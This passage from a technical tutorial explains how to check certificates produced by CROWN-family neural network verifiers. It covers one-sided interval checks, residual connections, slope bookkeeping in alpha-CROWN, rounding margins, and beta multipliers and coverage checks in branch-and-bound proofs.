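When only inputs remain, the target's value at x is therefore at least z. UPPER returns the target's maximum over the box, so z ≤ u_new. The checker has confirmed that u_new ≤ u, so z ≤ u. The same argument for −z gives z ≥ l. The hypothesis still holds after the checker adds the layer to the accepted set.

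After the last hidden layer, the same argument applies to the output expression e. Its value at x is at most UPPER(e), which is at most t. Since x was an arbitrary point of the box, the theorem follows.

Zhong and colleagues write the steps inside UPPER as two alternating inequalities. For a target layer k and an earlier layer ℓ, these are

z⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ A·a⁽ˡ⁾ + d and z⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ A·z⁽ˡ⁾ + d,

where the superscript l stands for ℓ, and A and d collect the current coefficients and constants. Drawing the lines turns the inequality in a⁽ˡ⁾ into one in z⁽ˡ⁾, and substituting the weights turns that into an inequality in the activations one layer earlier. The process ends at layer 0, where the activations are the inputs. For someone writing a checker, these inequalities make good test assertions: at any stage, evaluating both sides at a sample input should never produce a violation.

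The producer's calculation also works layer by layer. *Affine-Image Propagation* describes α-CROWN as a recursion in which a valid bound for one layer yields the next layer's intervals, then its relaxation, then its bound. TorchLean, the Lean framework of George and colleagues, contains a machine-checked theorem of this form. Its *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* states the theorem for an abstract step function.

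The proof does not depend on how the producer found an interval. The interval may come from α-CROWN, an exact solver or a guess, as long as the recomputation confirms it. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but PANDA rounds all values to integers, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the corresponding theorem for the rounded calculation.

### Why the comparison is one-sided

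The proof uses only l ≤ l_new and u_new ≤ u, so the claimed interval may be wider than the recomputed one. A wider interval is still true and only makes the secant looser. This comparison is easy to write backwards. A checker that required the claimed interval to lie inside the recomputed one would accept [−1, 0.2] for z3, whose recomputed interval is [−1, 2], and would reject the harmless [−1, 2.5].

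Requiring equality would also be sound. PANDA does this for its internal values. The producer proves that each interval end equals the calculated result, and only the final comparison with the claim is an inequality. Equality is less practical when the producer and checker are separate programs, since they may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. With a one-sided comparison, the producer can widen its intervals slightly to allow for these differences.

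Once a claimed interval passes, the checker has two true intervals for the neuron, the claimed one and the recomputed one. The pseudocode uses the claimed one from then on. The recomputed interval may be narrower, but switching to it does not always improve later bounds. Boetius and colleagues note that CROWN is not inclusion isotonic, meaning that shrinking the input interval does not always shrink the output interval.

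The same thing can happen with neuron intervals if the checker chooses slopes by the original CROWN rule (1 if u ≥ |l|, otherwise 0). From a claimed interval of [−2.1, 2] for z1 and z2, the rule picks slope 0 and the lower end of z3 is −1. From the narrower recomputed interval [−2, 2], it picks slope 1 and the lower end drops to −3. Recording the slopes in the witness removes this problem. If the checker also uses the claimed intervals, the producer knows exactly which lines the checker will draw.

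It also lets the checker work on all layers at once. The producer has to finish one layer before starting the next, because each layer's intervals are computed from those of earlier layers. The checker has all the claimed intervals from the start, so it can recompute layer 5 from those of layers 1 to 4 while another processor is still checking them. The result for layer 5 is conditional until every comparison has passed. If they all pass, the induction applies as before, and if any fails, the checker rejects the witness.

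### Why later neurons must not justify earlier ones

Working on several layers at once is safe because each interval still depends only on earlier ones. Without this restriction, a set of false intervals can support each other. Suppose that a witness claims z3 ≤ 0 in the running example and that the checker allows two rules:

- If z3 ≤ 0, then a3 = 0, so y ≤ 0.
- If y ≤ 0, then z3 ≤ 0, because y = a3 and ReLU never returns less than its input.

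Both rules are correct, and the two claims follow from each other, but neither follows from the box. A checker that confirmed each claim by assuming the other would find no mismatch and would accept y ≤ 0, even though z3 and y both equal 1 at x = (1, 0).

The pseudocode prevents this by adding an interval to the accepted set only after it passes its own check, and by letting UPPER read intervals only from that set. The checker should also take the order of the layers from the network, not from the witness. If the witness supplies an order, the checker has to confirm that every neuron comes after all the neurons that feed it.

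### Why checking boxes against boxes is not enough

A simpler checker would apply IBP to each layer's intervals and compare the result with the next layer's intervals. This check is sound and fast, and its induction is even shorter, but it rejects many correct CROWN witnesses.

In the running example, IBP gives [−1, 3] for z3, so the checker rejects the claimed interval [−1, 2]. Ruling out z3 = 3 requires the formulas for z1 and z2 in terms of the inputs, which a box does not contain. A producer could pass the check by claiming [−1, 3], but the resulting output bound of 2.25 is too weak to prove the claimed bound of 2.1.

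IBP can still check intervals that do not need CROWN. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that first runs IBP over the whole network, then tightens intermediate intervals with CROWN passes where unstable neurons exist. Similarly, a checker can run IBP on the accepted intervals first and skip the backward substitution for each claimed end that is no tighter than the IBP result. For z3, IBP confirms the lower end of −1 without any slopes, so the witness with slopes of 1 would pass after all. The upper end of 2 still needs the backward substitution.

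Luna also supports CROWN-IBP, which keeps the IBP intervals and skips the intermediate CROWN passes. This takes less compute but gives looser bounds. For a witness from a CROWN-IBP run, the box check is enough for all hidden neurons, and the checker needs only one backward substitution for each output bound.

### Forward and backward checks

Another design, the forward check, keeps more information than a box but still avoids going back to the input for every neuron. For each neuron, the witness contains two linear functions of the input, one at or below the neuron's value and one at or above it. The checker derives them from the functions of the neuron's parents, the neurons that feed it. For a weighted sum, the upper function uses each parent's upper function if its weight is positive and its lower function if the weight is negative.

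To bound a ReLU's output, the checker substitutes the pre-activation's upper function into the secant and its lower function into αz. This is valid because neither line has a negative slope. The interval used to construct the secant runs from the lower function's minimum over the box to the upper function's maximum.

The comparison is one-sided here too, so a claimed upper function passes if it is at or above the derived one everywhere in the box. The checker subtracts the derived function from the claimed one and evaluates the difference at the corner where it is smallest.

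For z3 in the running example, the forward check adds the upper functions (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, subtracts 1, and gets x1 + 1, just like the backward check. The results differ when the same neuron reaches the target along several paths with opposite signs. Let the next layer contain

p = a1 + a2 and q = a1,

and let a later neuron receive p − q. Neither p nor q can be negative, so their ReLUs change nothing, and p − q is simply a2.

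The backward check substitutes for p and q before it bounds a1 and a2 with lines. The two copies of a1 cancel, so p − q reduces to a2, which is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 and therefore at most 2. The forward check has already replaced p with its upper function, x1 + 2, and q with its lower function, which is 0 for slope 0. It gets p − q ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Other slopes don't help, because for any slope α between 0 and 1 the bound is (1 − α)x1 − αx2 + 2, and its maximum is still 3.

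The forward check loses precision because it uses the secant for a1 in p and the lower line for a1 in q, as if the two uses of a1 were different neurons. When the lower line has slope 0, the difference between the two bounds equals the gap between these lines, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1.

Robustness claims have the same form, since they concern the correct label's score minus a rival's score, and both scores depend on the same hidden neurons. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting would lose any cancellation between them. PANDA therefore combines the claim with the last weight matrix before the backward pass, so that it bounds the difference directly.

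*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduces an intermediate design, Relaxed-CROWN-v, which goes back at most v layers and then substitutes the linear functions already computed for the layer it has reached. With v = 1, it substitutes the functions for p and q and obtains a bound of 3. With v = 2, it continues to z1 and z2, the copies of a1 cancel, and the bound is 2.

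A forward check can thus reject a correct interval from a backward run, just as a box check can. The checker has to keep at least the dependencies that the producer used. For ordinary CROWN and α-CROWN witnesses, it therefore has to perform full backward substitution.

### Residual connections

In a residual network, a neuron can feed several later layers directly, so the layer-by-layer order becomes a topological order, in which each neuron comes after all its parents. The induction works as before, with "earlier in the order" replacing "in an earlier layer". George and colleagues use this order in their soundness argument, and their checker confirms the order and the parents' bounds before relying on them.

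Backward substitution needs more care because a neuron's coefficient can receive contributions from several later neurons. The checker must add all of them before it chooses a line for that neuron. It can do this by visiting the neurons in reverse order, so that it reaches every neuron that uses a1 before a1 itself.

Add a residual connection from a1 to the output of the running example, so that the output is a3 + a1. With the secant for a3 over [−1, 2],

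a3 + a1 ≤ 2(a1 + a2)/3 + a1 = 5a1/3 + 2a2/3.

The secants for a1 and a2 then give an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 3, at x = (1, 1). If a program overwrites the coefficient of a1 instead of adding to it, and keeps only the 1 from the residual connection, it bounds a1 + 2a2/3 and reports an upper bound of 8/3, about 2.67, which is too low. All neuron intervals in this calculation are correct, so checking them more carefully would not reveal the error.

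If the checker chooses the lines before adding the contributions, the bound is still valid but looser. For the output a3 − a1, the contributions to the coefficient of a1 are 2/3 and −1, which sum to −1/3. The checker therefore uses the lower line, and with slope 0 the bound is 4/3. If it treated the contributions separately, it would use the secant for the 2/3 and the lower line for the −1, and the bound would be 2. The forward check loses precision in the same way.

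Li and colleagues compare backward substitution to gradient computation, which uses the same accumulation rule. A programmer can therefore reuse the traversal from an automatic differentiation library, but not its formulas for the individual nodes.

### Intervals that the checker can skip

In a ReLU network, only upper lines depend on intervals. A neuron's interval can therefore be missing or false without affecting the proof if no pass that contributes to the final bound uses that neuron's upper line.

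To find the intervals that matter, the checker can start from the output. It replays the output bound with the claimed intervals and notes every neuron for which it uses an upper line. It then checks those intervals in the same way, which may add earlier neurons to the list. Each new entry comes before the target that required it, so the list cannot grow forever. The checker accepts once it has confirmed every interval on the list and the output bound meets the claim. The induction then covers only the listed intervals. (The exact verifier Marabou has a related procedure for removing unneeded parts of its proofs.)

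The slopes influence which intervals the checker needs. The table uses the three neurons of the running example, with α1 = 0 throughout.

| Claim | Slope for a3 | Upper lines used | Intervals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a3 ≤ 2 | none | a1, a2, a3 | z1, z2, z3 |
| a3 ≥ 0 | 0 | none | none |
| a2 − a3 ≤ 1.5 | 1/2 | a2 | z2 |
| a2 − a3 ≤ 1 | 1 | none | none |

In the last row, the lower line a3 ≥ z3 gives a2 − a3 ≤ a2 − (a1 + a2 − 1) = 1 − a1. Since a2 cancels, a1 ≥ 0 is enough to finish the proof. The bound is exact, and the checker used no neuron intervals.

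Stable neurons reduce the work by a smaller amount, because only one end of each interval needs checking. The upper line z of an "always on" neuron is valid as long as l ≥ 0, and the upper line 0 of an "always off" neuron is valid as long as u ≤ 0. Either check takes one backward substitution.

In a large network, most of the work the checker can skip is in the last hidden layer. If the claim is a single upper bound, the checker needs no interval for any neuron there whose coefficient in the output expression is negative or zero. In earlier layers, the checker usually has many targets and needs both ends of their intervals, with one pass for each end. If an unstable neuron feeds such a target with a nonzero weight, its coefficient is positive in one of the two passes, so the checker needs its interval.

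Which intervals the checker must check also depends on the activation function. For tanh and sigmoid, the lower lines need intervals too, so the checker can skip a neuron only if its coefficient is zero in every pass. For max-pooling, if the upper line is needed, the checker must add the intervals of all the pool's inputs to its list.

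## Recording a checkable witness from an optimised run

The checker confirms each end of a neuron interval with one backward substitution, using slopes from the witness. The producer computes the same interval many times while tuning the slopes. When the run ends, the intervals in memory may not have been computed from the slopes in memory, so a witness that accurately records both can fail the check.

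### What α-CROWN optimises

For fixed slopes α, backward substitution gives a linear function L(x, α) that is never larger than the target. Its minimum over the input box B is a valid lower bound. α-CROWN looks for the slopes that make this minimum as large as possible:

max over α of ( min over x in B of L(x, α) ), with every slope between 0 and 1.

For an upper bound, it minimises the maximum instead.

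The inner minimum comes directly from a corner of the box. For the slopes, the verifier takes projected gradient steps. In each step, it computes the bound, moves each slope a little in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest end. Xu and colleagues take 100 steps for the first bound on a problem. In the branch-and-bound search that follows, they take up to 10 steps for each case, stopping early if the bound proves the claim or no longer improves. The steps may miss the best slopes, so even the producer usually can't tell whether its slopes are optimal.

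The checker doesn't need to know this either. Take the target a1 − a2 in the running example. Its lower bound uses the lower line for a1 and the secant for a2:

a1 − a2 ≥ α1(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2 − 1 = (α1 − 1/2)x1 + (α1 + 1/2)x2 − 1.

The minimum over the box is −3 with α1 = 1 and −2 with α1 = 0. The true minimum is also −2, at x = (1, −1). Both bounds are valid, and every slope from 0 to 1/2 also gives −2. A proof that α1 = 0 is optimal would show that no other slope gives a better bound, but the claim does not involve other slopes.

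The checker therefore only tests that each slope lies in [0, 1]. This test is necessary because a slope of 1.2 would put the "lower" line at 2.4 for z = 2, where ReLU returns 2. The Lean framework TorchLean divides the work in the same way. Its *α-CROWN transfer step (graph dialect)* defines the calculation for fixed slopes without the optimisation loop, and its *α-CROWN configuration* lets a separate optimiser tune the slopes before the replay.

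### Why each target has its own slopes

Add a neuron to the running example that also receives the inputs through a skip connection:

z4 = a1 − x1 − x2.

Since z1 = x1 + x2, this neuron's true range is [0, 2]. The lower line for a1 gives z4 ≥ (α1 − 1)(x1 + x2), so the lower end is −2(1 − α1), which is best when α1 = 1. The lower end of z3 is −1 − 2·max(α1, α2), which is best when both slopes are 0. The table shows the two lower ends with α2 = 0.

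| Slope α1 | Lower end of z3 | Lower end of z4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | −1 | −2 |
| 1/2 for both | −2 | −1 |
| 1 for both | −3 | 0 |
| 0 for z3, 1 for z4 | −1 | 0 |

No shared value of α1 gives the last row, but the checker accepts separate values for separate targets.

auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, uses separate slopes by default. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, switching on `use_shared_alpha` makes all intermediate neurons of a layer share one set, which saves memory on very large models and gives slightly looser bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* also describes separate slopes for the lower and the upper bound.

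A witness format should therefore label each slope with its target, the end of the interval, and the neuron whose lower line the slope describes. One α per neuron is enough only if the producer used shared slopes. Separate slopes take more space because their number grows with the number of targets times the number of unstable neurons before them.

Passes that use only secants need no slopes, and neither do stable neurons, so the witness for the running example contains only two slopes.

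### Frozen and re-optimised intervals

The record needed depends on whether the verifier tunes only the output slopes, keeping all neuron intervals fixed, or also tunes the slopes used to compute those intervals.

auto_LiRPA runs CROWN once at the start to obtain initial slopes and, by default, then optimises only the bounds of the last layer. Such a run can involve two sets of slopes, the initial ones used to compute the intervals and the optimised ones used to compute the output bound. The producer has to save both.

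If the witness contains only the final slopes, the checker can reject a correct interval. For example, on the interval [−2, 2], the original CROWN rule gives a slope of 1, so the verifier fixes the lower end of neuron z4 at 0. If the verifier later tunes α1 to 0 for the output and records only that slope, the checker recomputes the lower end of z4 as −2 and rejects the interval.

The producer should save the initial slopes as numbers, even if a simple rule generated them. In auto_LiRPA's documentation, the default rule sets the lower slope to 1 when the slope of the upper line is greater than 1, and to 0 otherwise. The upper line is the secant, whose slope is always less than 1, so a checker built from this description would choose 0 every time. The original CROWN rule, to which the documentation refers, uses a threshold of 1/2.

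In the other mode, the intervals change during the optimisation. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team describes the verifier as optimising intermediate and final bounds jointly. The library does not do this by default, so a producer needs the run's configuration, not just the tool's name, to tell which mode was used.

Some intervals don't come from slopes in either mode. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the α,β-CROWN team describes using mixed integer programming, an exact method, to tighten as many neuron intervals as the time limit allowed, and α-CROWN for the rest. If slopes can't prove such an interval, as with [−1, 1] for z3, the producer has to either replace it with the CROWN interval before exporting or use a witness format that can hold the solver's proof.

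### Intervals kept from different iterations

Gradient steps don't improve every bound at every iteration, so a verifier may keep the best lower and upper bounds it has found for each neuron. This is sound because a bound proved at iteration 12 is still true at iteration 40. The final list of intervals may then combine bounds from different iterations.

Suppose the lower bounds of z3 and z4 share the slope α1, which is 0 at one iteration and 1 at a later one. With α1 = 0, the lower bounds are −1 for z3 and −2 for z4. With α1 = 1, they are −3 and 0. A verifier that keeps the highest lower bound for each neuron ends with −1 and 0. If it saves only the later slope, the checker recomputes −3 for z3 and rejects that interval, and if it saves only the earlier one, the checker recomputes −2 for z4 and rejects that interval instead.

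Separate slopes don't remove the problem if the verifier saves all the slopes from one iteration but the intervals from several. For example, the slopes for z3 may have been best at iteration 12 and those for z4 at iteration 40.

Luna's design includes what its developers call monotonic improvement of intermediate bounds. If this means that no interval may get looser during the run, neighbouring neurons can hold values from different iterations. In auto_LiRPA, the option `keep_best`, which is on by default, saves the slopes and bounds "at the best iteration", but the documentation doesn't make clear whether this is one iteration for the whole network or a separate one for each neuron. By default, the library also optimises a sum over all output bounds, and the iteration with the best sum need not be the best one for each bound. Another option, `start_save_best`, delays saving the best bounds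 until half of the planned iterations have passed.

A producer can check whether the slopes saved from its own run match the saved intervals by recomputing all the intervals from those slopes, without optimisation. If a saved interval is tighter than the recomputed one by more than rounding can explain, the saved slopes did not produce it.

One of two remedies is for the producer to store the slopes with each bound. Whenever it replaces the lower end of z3 with a better value, it also replaces the slopes for that end. In the example, it would store α1 = 0 for z3 and α1 = 1 for z4, and the checker would confirm both lower ends.

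The simpler remedy is to discard the saved intervals and recompute them all once from the final slopes. This needs no extra bookkeeping during the run, but some intervals get looser. With a final α1 of 1, the interval for z3 becomes [−3, 2] instead of [−1, 2]. The bound on y stays at 2, but the bound on the output a3 − a1 rises from 4/3 to 8/5 (with a slope of 0 for a1 in the output pass), so the witness no longer proves that a3 − a1 stays below 1.5.

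### Exporting the witness

Even with the right slopes, a replay doesn't always return the saved bound, because the earlier intervals may have changed since the verifier computed it. Narrower intervals can make a bound looser even when the slopes are fixed. Take a neuron with the pre-activation z5 = a2 − a1. Its upper end is 2 with α1 = 0, and its lower end is −3 with α2 = 1 or −2 with α2 = 0. Suppose that the output pass for a5 uses α1 = 1, which gives only z5 ≤ 3. Over [−3, 2], the secant then gives

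a5 ≤ 2(3 + 3)/5 = 2.4,

but over the narrower interval [−2, 2] it gives

a5 ≤ (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

If the verifier computed 2.4 and later improved the lower end of z5 from −3 to −2, the final intervals and the recorded slopes would give 2.5. A claim of a5 ≤ 2.45 would fail, although every number in the witness is correct.

The producer should therefore finish by running the checker's own calculation in layer order:

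1. For each end of each interval in the layer, take the slopes that gave the best saved value.
2. Recompute the end from these slopes and the intervals already exported for earlier layers.
3. Export the recomputed value, with a small margin for rounding, in place of the saved one.
4. After the last hidden layer, recompute the output bound and compare it with the claim.

If step 4 fails, the producer can keep the exported intervals fixed and tune only the output slopes for a few more iterations. In the example, changing α1 from 1 to 0 in the output pass lowers the bound on a5 to 2, which proves the claim.

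The functions in auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* cover only parts of this procedure. `save_intermediate` returns the lower and upper bounds of each layer, so the producer has to save the slopes separately. If the program calls `save_intermediate` before `compute_bounds`, the function returns IBP intervals, which may be too loose to prove the claim. For the replay, `reuse_alpha` makes a later call use saved slopes without optimising them.

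Three other arguments accept intervals from outside, and a checker must not use any of them for unproved intervals:

| Argument | What the library does with the supplied intervals | Effect of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| `interm_bounds` | uses them without recomputation | [−1, 0.2] for z3 goes straight into the secant |
| `reference_bounds` | recomputes, then uses the tighter value | 0.2 replaces the correct upper end of 2 |
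| `aux_reference_bounds` | decides from them which neurons are stable, and recomputes the unstable ones | a neuron falsely claimed to be stable is not recomputed |

The second argument is the easiest to misuse because the library does recompute the interval. But taking the tighter of the two values is safe only if both are proven.

### Widening intervals to allow for rounding

Rounding can still make the producer's results differ slightly from the checker's, especially since α,β-CROWN may run with only 32-bit numbers. auto_LiRPA's option for deterministic algorithms can make the library's own runs repeatable, but it can't make another program round the same way.

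In the running example, the producer might compute the upper end of z3 as 1.99999988, the largest 32-bit float below 2. The checker computes 2 and rejects the interval. To prevent this, the producer moves both ends outwards before export. If it moves them too little, the checker may still reject the interval, but widening can never make the checker accept a false claim, because the wider interval has to pass the same check.

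Raising the upper end of z3 from 2 to 2.001 loosens the bound on y only slightly, from 2 to 2.00033, which is still far below the claimed 2.1.

The producer has to widen the intervals in layer order, because wider intervals in one layer loosen the recomputed intervals in the next. If z1 and z2 go from [−2, 2] to [−2.001, 2.001], each secant rises by 0.0005, and the recomputed upper end of z3 becomes 2.001. A producer that widened every interval by 0.001 at the end of the run would record exactly 2.001, leaving no margin for rounding. With 1,000 such neurons feeding z3 at weight 1, the recomputed end would rise by 0.5, and widening by only 0.001 would fail the check. The export procedure above instead recomputes 2.001 from the widened first layer and then widens it to 2.002. If the producer also widens the lower end to −1.001, the final bound is y ≤ 2.00133.

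Three details can still spoil an otherwise correct export:

- **The size of the margin.** Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so a fixed margin of 0.000001 has no effect there. The margin should grow with the size of the number.
- **Conversion to text.** Ordinary rounding to three decimals turns an upper end of 2.0004 into 2.000 and makes the interval too narrow. The producer should round upper ends up and lower ends down. If it also shortens the slopes, it has to do so before it recomputes the intervals.
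- **Neurons that are barely stable.** Widening [0.000001, 3] by 0.001 makes the neuron unstable, and the run may have stored no slope for it. The producer should add a slope of 1, which keeps the old lower line z. A default of 0 would lower that line from 3 to 0 at z = 3. For a neuron that was barely always off, the right slope is 0.

### Why a symmetric tolerance is unsound

If the margin is put into the checker, so that it accepts any claimed upper end u within a tolerance τ of the recomputed u_new, the checker also accepts some values of u below u_new. For those values, it has no proof that the neuron stays below u.

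Suppose a neuron in a different network has pre-activation z = x1 + x2 − 1.99 on the same input box. Its true range is [−3.99, 0.01]. With τ = 0.01, the checker accepts the claim [−3.99, 0] and treats the neuron as always off. If the output is 1,000·ReLU(z), the checker then accepts the claim that the output is never above 0, although it is 10 at x = (1, 1).

A smaller tolerance makes the error smaller, but later layers can still magnify it. A single weight of 1,000 is unusual, but several layers of ordinary weights can magnify an error just as much. Errors from many neurons can also add up, and the tolerance allows new ones at every layer. Later checks don't catch these errors, because the checker computes the next layer's intervals from the ones it has already accepted.

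A tolerance on the final claim has a similar problem. If the checker accepts an output bound of 2.105 as proof of y ≤ 2.1 because the difference is below 0.01, it has proved only y ≤ 2.105, so it can report that weaker claim but not the original one.

The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into this problem with counterexamples. Earlier competitions let a counterexample violate the constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the verification problem. One tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. A tool still received full points if the output satisfied its constraints only to within 0.0001, but the organisers didn't use such a counterexample to penalise another tool that had reported a proof.

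A checker can safely tolerate small differences if it continues with the value it has proved. When u_new is slightly above u, the checker stores u_new as the neuron's upper end and uses it for all later secants. A checker that processes several layers at once must then repeat any calculation for a later layer that already used u.

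## Intervals that hold only inside one branch of the search

For the running example, one CROWN pass proves y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove a claim such as y ≤ 1.8. A verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, called branches, and bounds each one separately. If a branch's bound is still too weak, the verifier splits that branch again. This produces a tree with the original problem at the root and the unsplit branches at the leaves. Each branch adds an assumption about the input, and an interval proved under that assumption may be false for inputs outside the branch.

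### Splitting the box or the sign of a neuron

Input splitting cuts the box in two along one coordinate. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing the coordinate. One picks the longest edge. The other multiplies each edge's length by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and picks the edge with the largest product.

In the running example, splitting at x1 = 0 gives these bounds:

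- For x1 ≤ 0, both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 1]. Their secants give z3 ≤ (2x1 + 1)/3, so u3 = 1/3 and y ≤ 1/3.
- For x1 ≥ 0, both lie in [−1, 2]. Their secants give z3 ≤ (4x1 + 1)/3, so u3 = 5/3 and y ≤ 5/3.

The weaker bound, 5/3, holds for the whole box and proves y ≤ 1.8.

ReLU splitting keeps the box and assumes a sign for one unstable neuron. If z1 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0 and z3 = a2 − 1. The secant for a2 gives u3 = 1, so y ≤ 1. If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 = x1 + x2 and z3 ≤ (3x1 + x2)/2, so u3 = 2 and y ≤ 2.

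The second branch needs another split, on z2. With z2 ≥ 0, z3 is 2x1 − 1, and with z2 ≤ 0 it is x1 + x2 − 1. Both are at most 1, so the three leaves together prove y ≤ 1, the exact maximum.

### Which intervals a branch may use

An interval proved at one node of the tree holds for every input that satisfies the node's assumptions. The nodes below it keep those assumptions and add more, so they can use the interval too, but other branches can't.

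Suppose a producer takes the bound u3 = 1/3 from the left half of the box and uses it in the right half. The secant for a3 becomes (z3 + 1)/4, and the output pass gives y ≤ 2/3. This bound is false, because y = 1 at x = (1, 0).

The same mistake is harder to notice in the sign branches. If the producer takes u3 = 1 from the branch z1 ≤ 0 and uses it in the branch z1 ≥ 0, the secant is (z3 + 1)/2. Since z3 ≤ 2 in the branch z1 ≥ 0, the output bound is 1.5. This bound is true but unproven, like the earlier one from [−1, 0.8].

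Passing intervals down the tree is safe and sometimes gives tighter intervals than recomputing them. In the leaf where z1 and z2 are both at least 0, the checker replaces a1 with z1 and a2 with z2, which gives z3 = 2x1 − 1. The minimum of this expression over the box is −3, but the root's lower end of −1 is still valid in the leaf. The bounds on y above all use −1 where they need a lower end for z3.

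An interval from one branch can be used at the parent node only when combined with the intervals from the other branches. If the branches cover all of the node's inputs, the largest of their upper bounds is valid for the node. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) makes this a proof rule called merge. In the example, all three leaves give u3 = 1, so z3 ≤ 1 holds on the whole box, which could not be proved from a list of slopes and root intervals.

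### How β adds a split to the bound

Within a sign branch, the last step of backward substitution still takes the maximum over the whole box, including inputs that violate the branch's assumption. Consider the output q = a2 + x2, which equals the larger of x1 and x2. The secant for a2 gives

q ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1,

which is at most 2. The maximum is at (1, 1), where z1 = 2. In the branch z1 ≤ 0, this point is excluded and the expression is at most 1, but the corner evaluation does not use that fact.

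*Beta-CROWN* adds the assumption to the target with a multiplier β ≥ 0. For an upper bound on a target t:

- In the branch z_j ≥ 0, the product βz_j is never negative, so t ≤ t + βz_j.
- In the branch z_j ≤ 0, the product is never positive, so t ≤ t − βz_j.

The checker's routine UPPER makes this addition when it reaches the layer of z_j. After replacing the activations with lines, it adds β or −β to the coefficient of z_j, and then substitutes the weighted sums as usual. For q in the branch z1 ≤ 0, β = 1/2 gives

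q ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − (x1 + x2)/2 = 1.

The soundness proof needs only one more step, which is to show that the added term never lowers the target's value at any input in the branch. The maximum of the target plus this term over the whole box is then at least the target's maximum over the branch, so the final corner evaluation is still safe.

Finding a good β requires a search, as with the slopes α, but checking it does not. β = 2 is also valid for q, though it gives only q ≤ 4. In its experiments, *Beta-CROWN* tunes α and β together in 20 gradient steps. For fixed β, one pass has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary CROWN.

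The sign of the added term matters more than the value of β. With β = 1 in the branch z1 ≥ 0, subtracting βz1 instead of adding it would give z1 ≤ z1 − z1 = 0, but z1 can reach 2. Using β = −1 with the correct sign would have the same effect. The checker should therefore reject any β that is negative or belongs to a neuron not split on the current path, and it should take each sign from its own record of the splits on that path.

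*Beta-CROWN* states its formulas for lower bounds, which use −β for z ≥ 0 and +β for z < 0. These signs are the reverse of those in UPPER, so copying the formulas there gives false bounds.

Neuron intervals inside a branch can use multipliers too. For a neuron in layer k, *Beta-CROWN* uses the splits in earlier layers, since the substitution passes through those layers. Each target can have its own multipliers, so the witness has to label them by target, just as it labels the slopes.

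### Checking that the branches cover the box

Correct bounds in every leaf prove the claim only if each input in the box belongs to at least one leaf. If a producer sent only the left half of the split at x1 = 0, the checker would accept a correct proof of y ≤ 1/3 for that half, even though the bound is false for the whole box. A certificate for a single leaf, such as TorchLean's, therefore needs a separate check that the leaves cover the box.

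The simplest way to guarantee coverage is for the witness to name only the splits. The checker then creates both branches itself:

```
CHECK_NODE(node, box, signs, accepted)
    check the node's own intervals, in order, under box and signs,
        and add them to accepted
    if the node is a leaf:
        reject unless UPPER(e, accepted, box, signs) ≤ t
    if the node splits input i at m:
        reject unless m lies within the box's range for input i
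        CHECK_NODE(first child,  box with x_i ≤ m, signs, copy of accepted)
        CHECK_NODE(second child, box with x_i ≥ m, signs, copy of accepted)
    if the node splits neuron j:
        CHECK_NODE(first child,  box, signs and z_j ≤ 0, copy of accepted)
        CHECK_NODE(second child, box, signs and z_j ≥ 0, copy of accepted)
```

UPPER treats a neuron in `signs` as stable with the assumed sign and applies that neuron's β. If a child is missing, the checker rejects the proof. If both children prove the claim under their assumptions, it also holds under the parent's assumptions. By induction from the leaves up, the claim holds at the root, where the only assumption is the original box.

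The copies of `accepted` prevent one child from using the other's intervals. If both calls shared one list, the program would carry u3 = 1 from the branch z1 ≤ 0 into the branch z1 ≥ 0, which is the error described above.

The two branches may overlap. Gokavarapu requires them to be disjoint, but a proof for all inputs only needs them to leave no gap. An input with z1 = 0 belongs to both sign branches, and the claim holds for it in both. Gaps can arise when a producer rounds the endpoints of the sub-boxes on export, for example if one ends at 0.333 and the next starts at 0.334. Using a single value m for the endpoint they share avoids this.

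Without the tree, a checker would have to establish coverage from a list of leaves. For sign patterns, deciding whether an arbitrary list covers every combination is a co-NP-complete problem. For boxes, adding up the volumes works only if they are disjoint, because an overlap could hide a gap of the same size. (APTPchecker, a checker described later, reads proofs that take the form of a tree of activation patterns.)

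Some leaves contain no inputs. If z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then z3 = −1, so adding the assumption z3 ≥ 0 gives an empty leaf. The checker doesn't need a special rule for this, because it bounds y = z3 by z3 + βz3 = −1 − β, and a large enough β proves any upper bound on y. *Beta-CROWN* uses the same effect to detect empty branches during the search. If the optimiser stops before β is large enough, the verifier may split further than necessary, but its result is still sound.

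### Storing intervals per branch or reusing the root's

A producer can recompute the neuron intervals in every branch or keep those from the root. The next table compares the two choices for the running example. The sign search splits z1 first, then splits z2 in the branch where z1 ≥ 0.

| Split | Neuron intervals used | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| x1 at 0 | the root's | 2 |
| x1 at 0 | recomputed in each half | 5/3 |
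| signs of z1 and z2 | the root's, except for the split neurons | 4/3 |
| signs of z1 and z2 | recomputed in each leaf | 1 |

Splitting the input doesn't improve the output bound here if both halves keep the root's intervals, because the right half still includes x1 = 1, where the root's linear bound reaches its maximum of 2. A smaller box helps mostly by narrowing the neuron intervals. A sign split removes the split neuron's secant directly, so it can improve the output bound even if every later interval stays the same.

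*Beta-CROWN* updates only the intervals of the neurons whose signs it has split on, and keeps the root's intervals for the rest. Recomputing them in every branch was possible but too slow on the networks tested. Reusing the root's intervals made each bound looser but let the search process many more branches in the same time. With its faster branching rule, the verifier explored an average of about 208,000 branches per property on one CIFAR-10 network and about 41 on another.

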